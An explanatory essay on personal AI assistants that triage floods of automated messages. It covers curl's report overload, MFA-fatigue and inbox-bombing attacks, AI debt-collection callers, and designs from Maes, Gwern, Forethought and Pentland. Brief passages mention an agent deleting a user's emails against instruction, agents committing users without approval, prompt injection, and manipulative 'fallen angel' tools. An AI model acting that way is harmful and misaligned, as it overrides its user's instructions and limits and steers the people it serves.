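# Personal AI assistants as a defence against floods of automated messages and offers

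## How does a flood of automated messages wear a person down?

A triage agent is an AI system that sorts, summarises, delays or answers incoming messages for one person, its user. Its proponents present it as a remedy for an imbalance between senders and recipients. Software can now write emails, sales offers, legal claims, bug reports and reminders for almost nothing, while the person who receives them still reads at human speed. Each message comes from a counterparty, a person or organisation that wants something from the user, such as a sale or a payment.

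A flood is more messages than the recipient has time to examine. It can wear a person down, which means that volume, persistence or time pressure, rather than better reasons, leads them to concede, miss something or give up. Some counterparties do this on purpose. It can also happen without anyone intending it, as when a thousand senders each send one sensible message and the total is more than anyone can read.

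### The cost asymmetry

Suppose a person receives 120 messages a day and spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of one hour. At the same pace, ten times as many messages would take ten hours a day.

Providers charge for model output by the token, which is somewhat shorter than the average English word. A 150-word message is roughly 200 tokens, so the extra 1,080 messages come to about 216,000 tokens. They cost $2.16 to write at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or $10.80 at $50 per million. Leaving aside prompts and delivery, the sender pays between 24 cents and $1.20 for each hour of the recipient's time. At either price, a single sale or mistaken payment can cover the whole batch.

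Thirty seconds is also a low figure for any message that makes a claim someone has to check. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free file-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, and strangers send his project reports of suspected security flaws. His slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe such reports as easy to generate and hard to process, each taking hours to days of work.

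Examining all of the day's 1,200 messages would take ten hours, so a person with one hour to spare can examine only one in ten. Economists call it congestion when messages compete for limited attention in this way. If 20 of the messages were wanted, meaning ones the user would on reflection have chosen to see, a random pick would find two of them on average. People do better than random because they go by the sender's name, the subject line or the apparent effort behind a message. But cheap text generation makes some of these cues less reliable, so a recipient who already has too many messages to read can also find it harder to pick out the wanted ones.

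### Persistence and time pressure

In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems largely by sending a contractor login requests until the contractor approved one. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web. Each attempt to log in with it sent the contractor a request for approval, which at first kept the attacker out. Once the contractor had approved a request, the attacker reached several other employees' accounts and, through them, tools including the company's G-Suite and Slack.

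The contractor had no better reason to approve the request that succeeded than to approve the earlier ones. Uber does not explain why the contractor gave in. Exhaustion is an obvious guess, but repetition can work without it. If a person approves any one prompt by mistake with probability *p*, and the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, fifty prompts produce at least one approval about 64% of the time, even if the person stays equally alert throughout. Number matching, which makes the user type in a number from the login screen, helps by lowering *p*.

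Inbox bombing combines a flood of messages with time pressure. In May 2024, Microsoft described its use by a criminal group it tracks as Storm-1811. The attackers signed a target's address up for many email subscriptions, let the inbox fill, and then phoned the target, posing as IT support and offering to clear up the spam. Targets who accepted gave the caller remote access to their computers. The emails did not need to be persuasive because their purpose was to create an urgent problem, which the caller offered to solve before the target had time to wonder who was calling.

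### Volume: the case of curl

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting real security flaws. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of submissions were genuine vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in reports that language models had invented. Stenberg announced the closure in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and the bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

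In September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports a week, a small number by the standards of email, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). But its security team had only seven members, and assessing a report could take several of them hours or days. Whether messages amount to a flood depends on how long each one takes to handle. Curl was also unusual among open-source projects that paid for reports. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that hosted the bounty, showed flat or slightly falling volumes at others, such as Ruby and Rails. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the explanation.

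After closing its bounty, curl began taking reports on HackerOne again in March 2026, without rewards. Invented reports nearly disappeared, but by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, Stenberg found in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days on the reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

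The curl team then closed the channel for all of July. The maintainers decided to ignore a rule that required them to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, and no emergency arose. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records that they felt relief within days and went back to work they had neglected. This is one team's account of its own break, and Stenberg did not yet know whether the pause had helped attackers. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the stream of reports had caused the strain.

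About ten new reports arrived each day over one weekend in October and the days after it, according to *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). Assuming each report takes four hours, that is forty hours of work a day, or full-time work for five people.

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that maintainers would leave users exposed if they ignored everything written by a machine, as outsiders often advise, because the reports are now typically accurate, though far too long. Every one of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. The project can't simply decline the trivial ones either, because if it refuses to add a genuine flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will add it.

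So the project changed its rules instead. Since 26 October 2026 it has required reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people can help with them, and it keeps only the serious ones private. This leaves users more exposed, since attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Stenberg (2026) saw advantages in openness, but in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* he called the change "entirely triggered by the current avalanche of vulnerability reports". This kind of overload is hard to relieve, because most of the individual messages deserved an answer. An agent that removed junk would have saved curl a great deal of work in 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 there was little junk left to remove.

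The web browser project Ladybird also stopped accepting pull requests (proposed changes to its code) from the public on 5 June 2026. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, argues that a substantial patch used to imply substantial effort, which was a reasonable sign of good faith. With AI tools, a substantial patch no longer implies that effort, and an attacker needs only one well-disguised flaw in a browser. Kling does not say that submissions had swamped the maintainers, but without that sign of good faith, contributions from strangers needed more scrutiny than before, and the project chose to do without them, including the good ones.

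### What psychology supports

Two large replication projects found little support for ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that one act of restraint leaves less for the next. It is the best-known version of the idea that people resist the first hundred requests, run out of willpower and agree to the next. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger reported an effect of 0.04 standard deviations among 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, with a confidence interval that included zero. In 2021 a team led by Kathleen Vohs, who had published evidence for the theory, reported a main estimate of 0.06 among 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, which was also not distinguishable from zero. Both projects used short laboratory tasks, so they are weaker evidence about how months of unwanted mail affect someone.

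Decision fatigue is the related claim that a long run of decisions makes later ones worse. The evidence from real workplaces conflicts. A much-cited study of parole hearings found that judges were more likely to release prisoners in the morning or after a food break, though critics have argued that it overestimated the effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Fatigue could explain this result, but haste explains it equally well, since an analyst with more forecasts to issue has less time for each.

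The strongest test so far found no evidence of decision fatigue. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied a Swedish telephone service on which nurses judge how urgently each caller needs care. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before getting access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They reasoned that if fatigue affects decisions, tired nurses should more often give their own most common answer for that type of complaint, and should rate cases as more urgent to be safe.

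The study compared nurses whose shifts overlapped between one and five in the afternoon. Those near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same pool of patients as those who had just started. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls; the second had worked for little over half an hour and handled about four. This comparison used 9,648 calls, and a second comparison, of busy stretches before and after breaks, used another 4,940. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the predicted one.

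Andersson and colleagues aimed to detect an effect half as large as one found in an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift. They do not rule out a weaker effect or one specific to other settings. Their pilot data also suggest a possible source of some earlier positive findings. When they sorted calls by time of day, as studies in this field often do, they saw a pattern resembling fatigue, but the kind of patient who calls also changes over the day.

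This carries over only partly to an inbox, because the nurses were trained, they handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, and nobody was trying to trick them. The curl maintainers plainly did tire of messages, so it would not be safe to conclude that people never do.

 What the evidence does not support is a defence, or a sales pitch for one, that depends on willpower running down like a battery.

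The main harms are lost time and missed messages. Each message takes a little time to read, so a flood of them takes a lot, and people miss messages once they run out of time to read them. People who protect themselves by closing a channel miss things too. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) describes how Gwern phoned his great-aunt to ask a favour and always found her voicemail full. Her daughter explained that this was deliberate, because there were too many phone scams and the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls. She screened everything through her daughter instead, which kept out the scammers but also a relative she would presumably have liked to hear from.

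Some messages give notice of something that will happen unless the recipient objects, such as a subscription renewing or a charge becoming final when the dispute period ends. A recipient who never opens such a message gets the sender's chosen outcome by default. The Swedish nurses did not drift towards their habitual answers when tired, but they heard every caller, whereas someone who leaves a message unopened makes no judgement about its contents.

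### Do machines persist better than people?

If persistence works by repetition, a machine that never tires should be better at it than a person, and debt collection offers a direct test. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses calls by a large Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The AI caller followed a script that applied time pressure. It usually asked for repayment within two hours and would extend the deadline only to the end of the day.

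The lender ran its own randomised experiment. Each month it set aside a random 10% of the larger loans on which borrowers had fallen behind for a second time. AI callers handled half of these from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then humans took over. Humans handled the other half throughout. Choi and colleagues measured the present value of repayments as a share of the amount overdue. The AI group was 12 percentage points behind by day 5, 2 points behind by day 10 and 0.8 points behind by day 30. After a year, the borrowers who had started with AI callers had still repaid about 1% less. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments.

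The lender left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding to AI callers permanently, while humans took over larger ones by day 6. In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues looked at loans just below and just above that cutoff and found that AI was behind by 9 points after a month and by about 5 points after a year.

The AI did worse than human callers on these figures, but it was not always the more persistent caller. On the small loans, humans called two to four times as often as the AI during the first 25 days. Humans later called less, while the AI kept calling each borrower who still owed money almost twice a day through day 360, which may be how it narrowed the gap after the first month. Call frequency explains only part of the early gap. In the randomised group, the longer interval between AI calls accounted for perhaps 1.7 of the 8.8 points by which the AI trailed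 on the first day of calling. The conversations seem to have mattered more. Borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

These callers were also primitive by present standards. The data run from 2021 to 2023, the AI sorted what borrowers said into seven categories, and its synthetic voice was easy to recognise. Being recognised as machines may account for a large part of the callers' handicap. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human staff did. When the AI callers disclosed at the start of the call that they were machines, their success rate fell by 80%. A caller that passes for human might therefore do much better, at least until people start to assume that every caller is a machine.

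AI callers can be worth using even if they collect less per call than people do, because each extra call costs the lender almost nothing. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' pay, the gap between human and AI callers on loans of around 300 yuan (about $42) was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, humans kept a small advantage when loans were weighted by size. AI calling therefore came closest to being worthwhile on the smallest loans, where human effort is hardest to justify. Without a legal limit on calls, a borrower who owed $42 could be called almost twice a day for a year.

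## What kinds of protective assistant have been proposed and built?

The idea of putting software between people and their messages is much older than language models. In a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon held that recipients bear most of the cost of information. When he asked friends what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it, the answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel.

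Simon concluded from this that a new computer or department relieves everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An assistant can meet this condition and still not help enough. Suppose it turns each of 1,200 daily messages into one line that takes five seconds to read. The user then needs 100 minutes instead of ten hours, which is still too long for someone who has only one hour.

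He also recalled his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A fast talker can make arguments faster than a listener can find their flaws, and waiting until the next day removes that advantage.

### Agents that learn from their user

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, built some of the first software assistants for email. Maes (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, modelled hers on a personal assistant who learns the job by watching. The agent recorded what its user did and imitated it in similar situations. It also learned from corrections and from made-up examples that the user gave it.

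Her group's mail agent, Maxims, worked with Eudora, a popular mail program of the time, and prioritized messages by features such as the sender. According to MIT News, agents could also ask other users' agents what they would do in a situation, and learned over time which ones gave good advice. Maes's best-known article on the subject, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), let users set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted alone if its confidence in a prediction was above the "do-it" threshold, and only made a suggestion if its confidence was lower but still above the "tell-me" threshold.

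In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, Maes said she suspected that her mail system would become a product within about two years. In 2010 Google added Priority Inbox to Gmail, which ranks mail by predicting what each user will act on. Maes also said, in remarks recorded by Elon University, that agents would always make mistakes, because anyone who delegates a task to a person or a program gives up some accuracy.

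### From sorting to committing

How sure an agent must be before it acts should depend on what it is allowed to do. If an agent only sorts messages, it changes their order, and the user can fix a mistake by looking further down the list. If it summarises them, the user reads the agent's words instead of the sender's. An agent that delays messages can apply Simon's father's rule to a demand for an answer within the hour, but it can also hold back a genuine notice until the deadline has passed.

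When an assistant replies to a message, even a polite refusal shows the sender that mail at the address is being read, and a careless answer can reveal much more. The greatest power an assistant can have is to commit the user by paying, signing or accepting terms. The user can't undo a mistaken commitment alone, because the other party may not want to give back what it received.

A user can grant these powers separately. They might let an agent draft replies but not send them, or accept a new appointment but not a new contract.

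### Gwern's digital twin

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, would give an agent nearly all of these powers. *Guardian Angels* proposes a separate language model for each person, which keeps training on that person's emails, chat logs and decisions until it can predict what they would say and do. The model would screen all their messages, write and plan for them, and supervise other agents on their behalf. Branwen's great-aunt had retreated from using her telephone, which made him ask why he should cope any better in a few years. He already struggled to detect simple AI-written text and was ignoring more and more cold emails.

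Gwern does not trust ordinary chatbots with the job. Their makers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, and he thinks these companies stand to gain more by replacing their users than by making them more productive. A chatbot will also follow instructions from almost anyone whose text it processes, which leaves it open to prompt injection, where an AI system treats part of a message as an instruction. And an hour spent correcting a chatbot doesn't change the underlying model, so the same error can return in the next session.

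Gwern's remedy for the forgetting is dynamic evaluation, an older technique in which a model keeps updating its weights on new text while in use. Each correction becomes training data. To judge when to ask for help, the system could run several slightly different copies of the model and measure how much their predictions of what the user would want differ. It would ask the user about the most uncertain and informative cases and train on the answers. Gwern expects many questions at first, falling to "a few hard, informative questions per day". He doesn't want them to stop, because an agent that never asks is probably overconfident.

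He sets three principles on which a design must not compromise:

- Enhancement: the agent should amplify what its user can do, and not substitute for the user to someone else's benefit.
- Mental sovereignty: nobody else, including the supplier, should build in ways of steering the user.
- Self-actualisation: the agent should help users develop their own ideals and character, so that there is something worth emulating.

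Gwern tells designers to aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. He sets this target to discourage skimping, not as an estimate of running costs, which he gives only relative to those of a fixed model. He says a continually trained model costs more than three times as much to run, and a set of three copies more than six times as much, although multiplying his own figures gives nine. A smaller model might reduce the cost somewhat.

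Screening alone should cost less. If 1,200 messages a day average 200 tokens each, the agent has to read 7.2 million tokens a month. At $10 to $50 per million tokens, that would cost $72 to $360, not counting any lengthy reasoning about the messages. But Gwern wants a system that does most of its user's work. He would sell it first to executives and researchers, then to everyone else as prices fall, so people like his great-aunt would be among the last to get one.

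He knew of no service that came close to what he wanted. In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype that would first be trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing and chat logs. Few people have that much text, so a success would not show that the method works for a typical user.

Readers who replied to the essay doubted that a copy of someone is automatically an ally, since a person who wants to be admired may end up with a twin that wants admiration for itself. Gwern also wants the twin to produce the user's kind of work at a higher quality. One critic replied that most of the difficulty lies in that improvement, because anyone who could make a copy of a person smarter without distorting its values would have nearly solved the general problem of aligning AI. The same critic saw an advantage in the standard assistant personality, which lets researchers focus their safety work on one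 character instead of millions.

Another objection concerns which of a person's wishes the agent should copy. Should it help someone addicted to sports betting to find better odds, or to stop? The problem arises even for an agent that only sorts mail. A gambler may open every bookmaker's offer, and a model trained on this behaviour will put those offers at the top, even though the gambler might, on reflection, have preferred never to see them.

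One reader suggested splitting the twin into several agents, each with a narrow power of attorney. A shopping agent could not accept a legal settlement, and a legal agent would hold only the papers for its case. This loses some of the benefit of a single model with all of its user's information. But it looks like the better starting point for protection against a flood of automated messages, because it limits what a thief can steal or an agent can sign by mistake, and it doesn't require a perfect imitation of a human being first.

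### Forethought's angel on the shoulder

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the name "guardian angel" for a much less ambitious tool. Its *Design Sketches*, a rough research note from January 2026, describes five tools to help people make decisions they will later endorse. One of them, the guardian angel, runs on top of the user's mail, chat, documents and phone, and mainly watches what the user is about to do.

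The system first gathers context, such as recent typing, the recipients of a message, earlier commitments and how full the calendar is, and keeps this on the user's device where possible. Detectors then look for common risks, including financial, legal and security ones, and for signs that the user is tired, hurried or upset. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the system may do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It can also alert a trusted person if the user has opted in. It offers alternatives, such as putting the decision off or getting a second opinion.

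Such a tool would not have reduced the number of login requests the Uber contractor received, but it might have intervened before the contractor approved one. It also suits inbox bombing, because the victim has to take an unusual step in a hurry. The detector for hurry seems better founded than the one for fatigue, because Andersson and colleagues found little sign of decision fatigue among Swedish nurses.

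Another of the five sketches, a recommender for news and social media, is closer to triage. A few days after users read something, it would ask them whether it had been worth their time, and it would learn from their answers as well as from clicks. This could help with the gambler's mail. But Forethought warns that people may not judge their past reading accurately, and that a good system may need a lot of this kind of data before anyone wants to use it.

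The guardian angel also needs to be reliable, because it would merely annoy people if it were often wrong. If someone takes 300 small actions a day and the detectors wrongly flag 2% of them, that person will be interrupted needlessly six times a day. Forethought also expects that many people will not care enough to seek these tools out, and that nobody will use them without a high degree of trust. It suspects that some of the people who would gain most from a related coaching tool are among the least likely to adopt it.

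The note also mentions "fallen angels", which are similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A protective tool could become one with little change. For example, a tool that detects when a user is too rushed to decide well would also be valuable to anyone selling to that user.

### Pentland's loyal agents

Alex Pentland, a computational social scientist at MIT and Stanford, has been developing personal agents with the magazine and testing organisation Consumer Reports. His group asked residents of Washington, D.C. how the city government should use AI. In SuperDataScience's *Why AI Keeps Failing Society*, he recalls that they wanted an AI to defend them against the city by dealing with regulations, finding opportunities they might otherwise miss and filling in forms. In *Sandy Pentland* (2025), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he sympathises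 with people who have two jobs and three children and still have to get through the paperwork.

His proposed defender is a "loyal agent" that belongs to its user, runs on a phone or laptop and uses personal data without sharing it. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025) reports a talk in which he argued that such an agent should have a legal duty to act in its user's best interest, much as a doctor does, and that existing law provides for this. When shopping, it would compare specifications, prices and other buyers' experiences, and ignore the smiling people in advertisements. He expected the first trials by early 2026, with Consumer Reports subscribers who volunteered, to test whether people saved money and avoided scams, and whether the benefits were evenly spread.

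Pentland adds collective defence, which the other two proposals largely lack. He compares it to the farmers' cooperatives that broke the hold of the big eastern banks in nineteenth-century America. Members would pool what they learn about scams and good deals, so that one person's bad experience could protect the rest. Maes's agents consulted one another in a similar way. When a sender tries the same message on a million people, sharing information could matter more than how well each agent models its own user.

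He told the podcast that AI should advise people and direct their attention, but that they should not let it make decisions for at least the next several years because it isn't reliable enough. His partners describe assistants that do more than advise. In Consumer Reports' comic strip *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender*, the defender manages purchases, handles support inquiries and negotiates returns. *Loyal Agents*, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's description of the joint project, also includes agents that buy, negotiate and switch services for consumers. Pentland (2026), in *Trusted AI*, found that regulation to help individuals thrive was moving more slowly than work on agents in trade and finance.

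*Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) proposes a related design, in which people send trusted personal agents to question and contest the decisions that institutions' AI systems make about them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) focuses more on who controls the agent, and recommends running it on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

### What people can use in 2026

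Phone makers have automated the job that the great-aunt's daughter does herself. Google introduced Call Screen on its Pixel phones in 2018. An automated voice asks callers who they are and what they want, and the user reads the answers before deciding whether to pick up. Apple added a similar feature to the iPhone with iOS 26 in September 2025. Callers have to spend some time answering before the user spends any. This deters human callers more than automated ones, because a machine can answer the questions without taking up a person's time.

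The large mail services have expanded from sorting mail to summarizing it. In January 2026 Google announced an AI Inbox for Gmail, which gives the user a briefing of suggested tasks and topics to catch up on.

People can also build their own sorter. In *Triage embedding classifier*, Wiggins trained one on his own habits, with labels such as "FYI" and "ignore". A prediction counts as confident only if the top label scores above 0.5 and is clearly ahead of the next, which is close to Maes's idea of a threshold. The classifier labelled 74 of 90 messages correctly.

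The automation company Make sells a similar ready-made system, in which an AI agent sorts the mail arriving in a Gmail inbox. The customer pays for each email the system fetches and again for each one the agent processes. Make's *How to use an AI agent to sort emails* therefore recommends putting ordinary filters in front of the agent, for example to exclude promotions and very short messages. This saves money, but a flood of messages still costs the recipient something. Crude rules also now decide which messages reach the agent, so it could miss a one-line note from a friend.

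General-purpose agents have the widest powers. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. People can also install open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Some agents wait for approval before each action, while others carry out whole tasks unsupervised. The developer, the company that deploys the agent or the user may make that choice. An agent that can reschedule a doctor's appointment can reply to messages and make commitments on its user's behalf. An agent with access to a mailbox can also do damage, as when one deleted its user's emails after losing track of an instruction not to delete them.

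The table compares what each system may do. "Open" means that the published description leaves the matter undecided.

| System | Sort | Summarise | Delay | Reply | Commit the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxims (1990s prototype) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Guardian Angels* (proposal) | Yes | Open | Open | Yes, in the user's style | Yes, asking when unsure |
| Forethought's guardian angel (proposal) | No | Risks only | Suggests that the user wait | Suggests rewording | No |
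| Pentland's loyal agent (in development) | Flags scams and good deals | Yes | Open | Fills in forms | Not for several years, on his advice |
| Consumer Reports' AI defender (illustration) | Compares products | Yes | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Phone call screening (product) | Some versions block suspected spam | Shows the caller's answers | Briefly | Set questions only | No |
| Gmail's AI Inbox (product) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
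| Wiggins's classifier (home-made) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| General agents with mailbox access (product) | Yes | Yes | If told to | Yes | Yes, sometimes without approval |

Delay gets surprisingly little attention, although it is the easiest way to counter time pressure and requires hardly any intelligence from the assistant. The products that can make commitments on their users' behalf are general tools for getting things done, and their makers did not design them mainly as a defence. A user who wants to use one for protection has to decide what it may do alone and trust it to stay within those limits.

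## How does the agent decide what reaches its user?

Suppose someone claiming to be the user's landlord emails new bank details for the rent and asks for confirmation by Friday. A triage agent has to work out who sent the message, what the sender is asking for, and how likely the user is to want the message. The agent can then deliver it, hold it for later, answer it, discard it, or escalate (ask the user what to do).

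### One message, step by step

The agent first checks who sent the message. If an email appears to come from the user's landlord, a mail server can verify that it came from the domain in its address, but not that the domain belongs to the landlord. So the agent also checks whether the address is in the user's contacts.

Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, measured how much a contact list helps to identify a sender's relationship to the inbox's owner, such as client, supplier or relative. The test used 231 emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox. For 63% of them, another message from the same address was already labelled with the relationship, and copying that label was correct 98.6% of the time. The best of three language models, given only the message itself, was correct 60% of the time. Always guessing the most common relationship would have been correct 50% of the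 time.

Next, the agent reads the message and compares it with earlier mail. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the new email, a few of the user's past legitimate emails, and the reputation of the new email's domains and links. This is meant to reduce the number of legitimate emails flagged as phishing, since a message that looks odd to a stranger may be ordinary for this user.

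Examples of known scams can help too. In a preliminary test in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages on its own, but only 3.5% when it could consult labelled scams. The share of scams it missed fell less, from 7.3% to 5.8%. The scams were synthetic, so real ones may be harder to detect.

The agent uses this evidence to estimate *p*, the probability that the user wants the message, and to choose an action. The landlord's email may well have a high *p*, but it comes from an unknown address and asks for money, so the agent should escalate it rather than answer. The agent could hold a newsletter until the evening, or confirm a dentist's appointment if the user has allowed it to.

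### Learned statistics and written instructions

Gmail's Priority Inbox shows how software estimated such probabilities in 2010. According to Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, it used hundreds of features, such as the share of a sender's mail that the user had read, recent terms in the subject line, and whether the user had started the thread. The system multiplied each feature by a learned weight and added up the results to get a score *s*. It then converted the score into a probability that the user would act on the message within a set time:

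*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

The score combined a model of all users with a personal model of how each user differed from the rest. Google tested the combination on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The general model alone misjudged 45% of them. Personal weights reduced the error rate to 38%, and personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. People mostly marked messages that the system had misjudged, so these figures overstate its usual error rate. The system was about 80% accurate on a control group.

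Google's Priority Inbox treated opening a message as a sign that it was important, but people also open a lot of mail that merely interests them, as a gambler does with bookmakers' offers. Users also differed widely in how much mail they wanted marked as important. Google couldn't predict this from their behaviour, so it let them adjust the threshold by correcting the system.

Priority Inbox saved its users a modest amount of time. Google employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar volumes. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) put the saving at 15% for typical Gmail users, but those who chose to use the feature may have differed from those who didn't.

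A language model can instead follow written instructions, such as "a request is a message whose sender needs an answer or an action". These work from the first day, and the user can change them by editing a sentence.

Lucca compared the two approaches on the same inbox. A simple statistical classifier, trained on about two hundred labelled emails, identified the type of message (request, update, newsletter and so on) correctly 77% of the time. The best language model tested, Gemma 4 26B, was right 74% of the time without any training on that inbox, a difference that could be due to chance. Always answering "update" would have been right 57% of the time. The owner's existing agent had been displaying labels from keyword rules and an earlier language model, and only 28% of them were right. Nobody had known this because the system's only record of the correct labels was its own output.

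Statistical classifiers remain much cheaper to run than language models. Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Argo*, estimate that labelling email with GPT-4.1 at current volumes would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Their system uses a trained classifier for some labels. For others, it tries a small language model first and moves to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is too low. This cut costs by a factor of about 150 with almost no loss of quality, although quality was measured by agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with the recipient.

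The price of screening emails with a model hardly matters for a single user. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) paid between 1.5 and 10 cents per thousand emails to have four small or mid-priced models judge sender details and other metadata.

### When is a message worth delivering?

A probability alone doesn't settle whether to deliver a message. Let *c* be the time it takes to read, and *L* the loss from missing it if it was wanted, also measured in time. Delivering the message costs *c* either way. Withholding it costs nothing if it was unwanted and *L* if it was wanted, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The agent should therefore deliver when

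*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a message takes 30 seconds to read and missing it would cause ten hours (36,000 seconds) of trouble, as a lapsed insurance policy might. The threshold is then 30 / 36,000, or 0.083%, so the agent should deliver any such message with at least a 1 in 1,200 chance of being wanted, which lets through a lot of junk. If missing it would cause only ten minutes of trouble, the threshold rises to 5%. The agent therefore needs a rough estimate of *L* as well as *p*. It should deliver a message with a 1% chance of being a court notice, but can withhold one with a 4% chance of being a concert announcement the user wants.

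A threshold as low as 0.083%, or one in 1,200, is hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,200 withheld messages was wanted, someone would have to look through about 3,600 of them and find none that the user wanted.

Models' own probabilities are also far too rough for this. In the test by Malik and colleagues, the stated probability of phishing differed from the actual frequency by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. The best-calibrated system in Lucca's study was off by 4 to 11 points. But an agent doesn't have to take these numbers literally. If it ranks messages in roughly the right order, it can choose the cutoff whose mistakes would have harmed its user least on past mail.

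The delivery rule also works only if the user has time to read everything that passes. If 20 of 9,820 messages are wanted, one picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being wanted. With *L* at ten hours, that chance is high enough to make every message worth reading, but reading them all would take 82 hours. When the user can't read everything, time spent on one message is taken from another, so the agent should rank messages by *p* × *L* and deliver them from the top until the user's time runs out.

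An agent can rank messages without estimating probabilities. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Preum, 2026) sorts a doctor's inbox by having language models compare two patients' messages at a time and pick the more urgent one. Its benchmark contains 1,569 messages. Small models trained on such comparisons scored 15 to 16 points higher at sorting than untrained models of the same size.

### What a flood does to a good filter

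Two numbers describe how well an agent sorts messages. Recall is the share of wanted messages that it delivers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unwanted messages that it delivers. Precision, the share of delivered messages that were wanted, depends on both numbers and on how many unwanted messages arrive.

If a user receives 1,000 messages in a day and wants 20 of them, an agent with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate delivers 19 of the wanted messages and about 20 of the 980 unwanted ones, so its precision is 49%. Reading the delivered messages takes about 19 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for all 1,000.

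Now suppose unwanted mail grows tenfold while the agent filters as well as before. It still delivers 19 wanted messages, but also about 196 unwanted ones. Precision falls to 9%, and reading them all takes about 1 hour 48 minutes.

To get back to 20 unwanted messages, the agent needs a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. This requires a stricter threshold, which also blocks more wanted mail. The size of that increase depends on how well the agent's scores separate wanted from unwanted messages. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, recall drops from 95% to about 79%, and the user misses four wanted messages a day instead of one. The table compares several settings under the same assumption.

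| Unwanted messages that day | Threshold | Wanted delivered, of 20 | Unwanted delivered | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 2% false alarms | 19 | 20 | 19 min |
| 980 | Set for a ten-hour loss per miss | 19.9 | 159 | 1 h 30 min |
| 9,800 | 2% false alarms | 19 | 196 | 1 h 48 min |
| 9,800 | 0.2% false alarms | 16 | 20 | 18 min |
| 9,800 | Set for a ten-hour loss per miss | 19.6 | 529 | 4 h 34 min |

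On the quieter day, the 2% setting is the best choice only if missing a message is about as bad as losing 12 minutes. Someone who expects an occasional message worth ten hours of their time should accept an hour and a half of reading, unless the agent can tell which messages might be that important.

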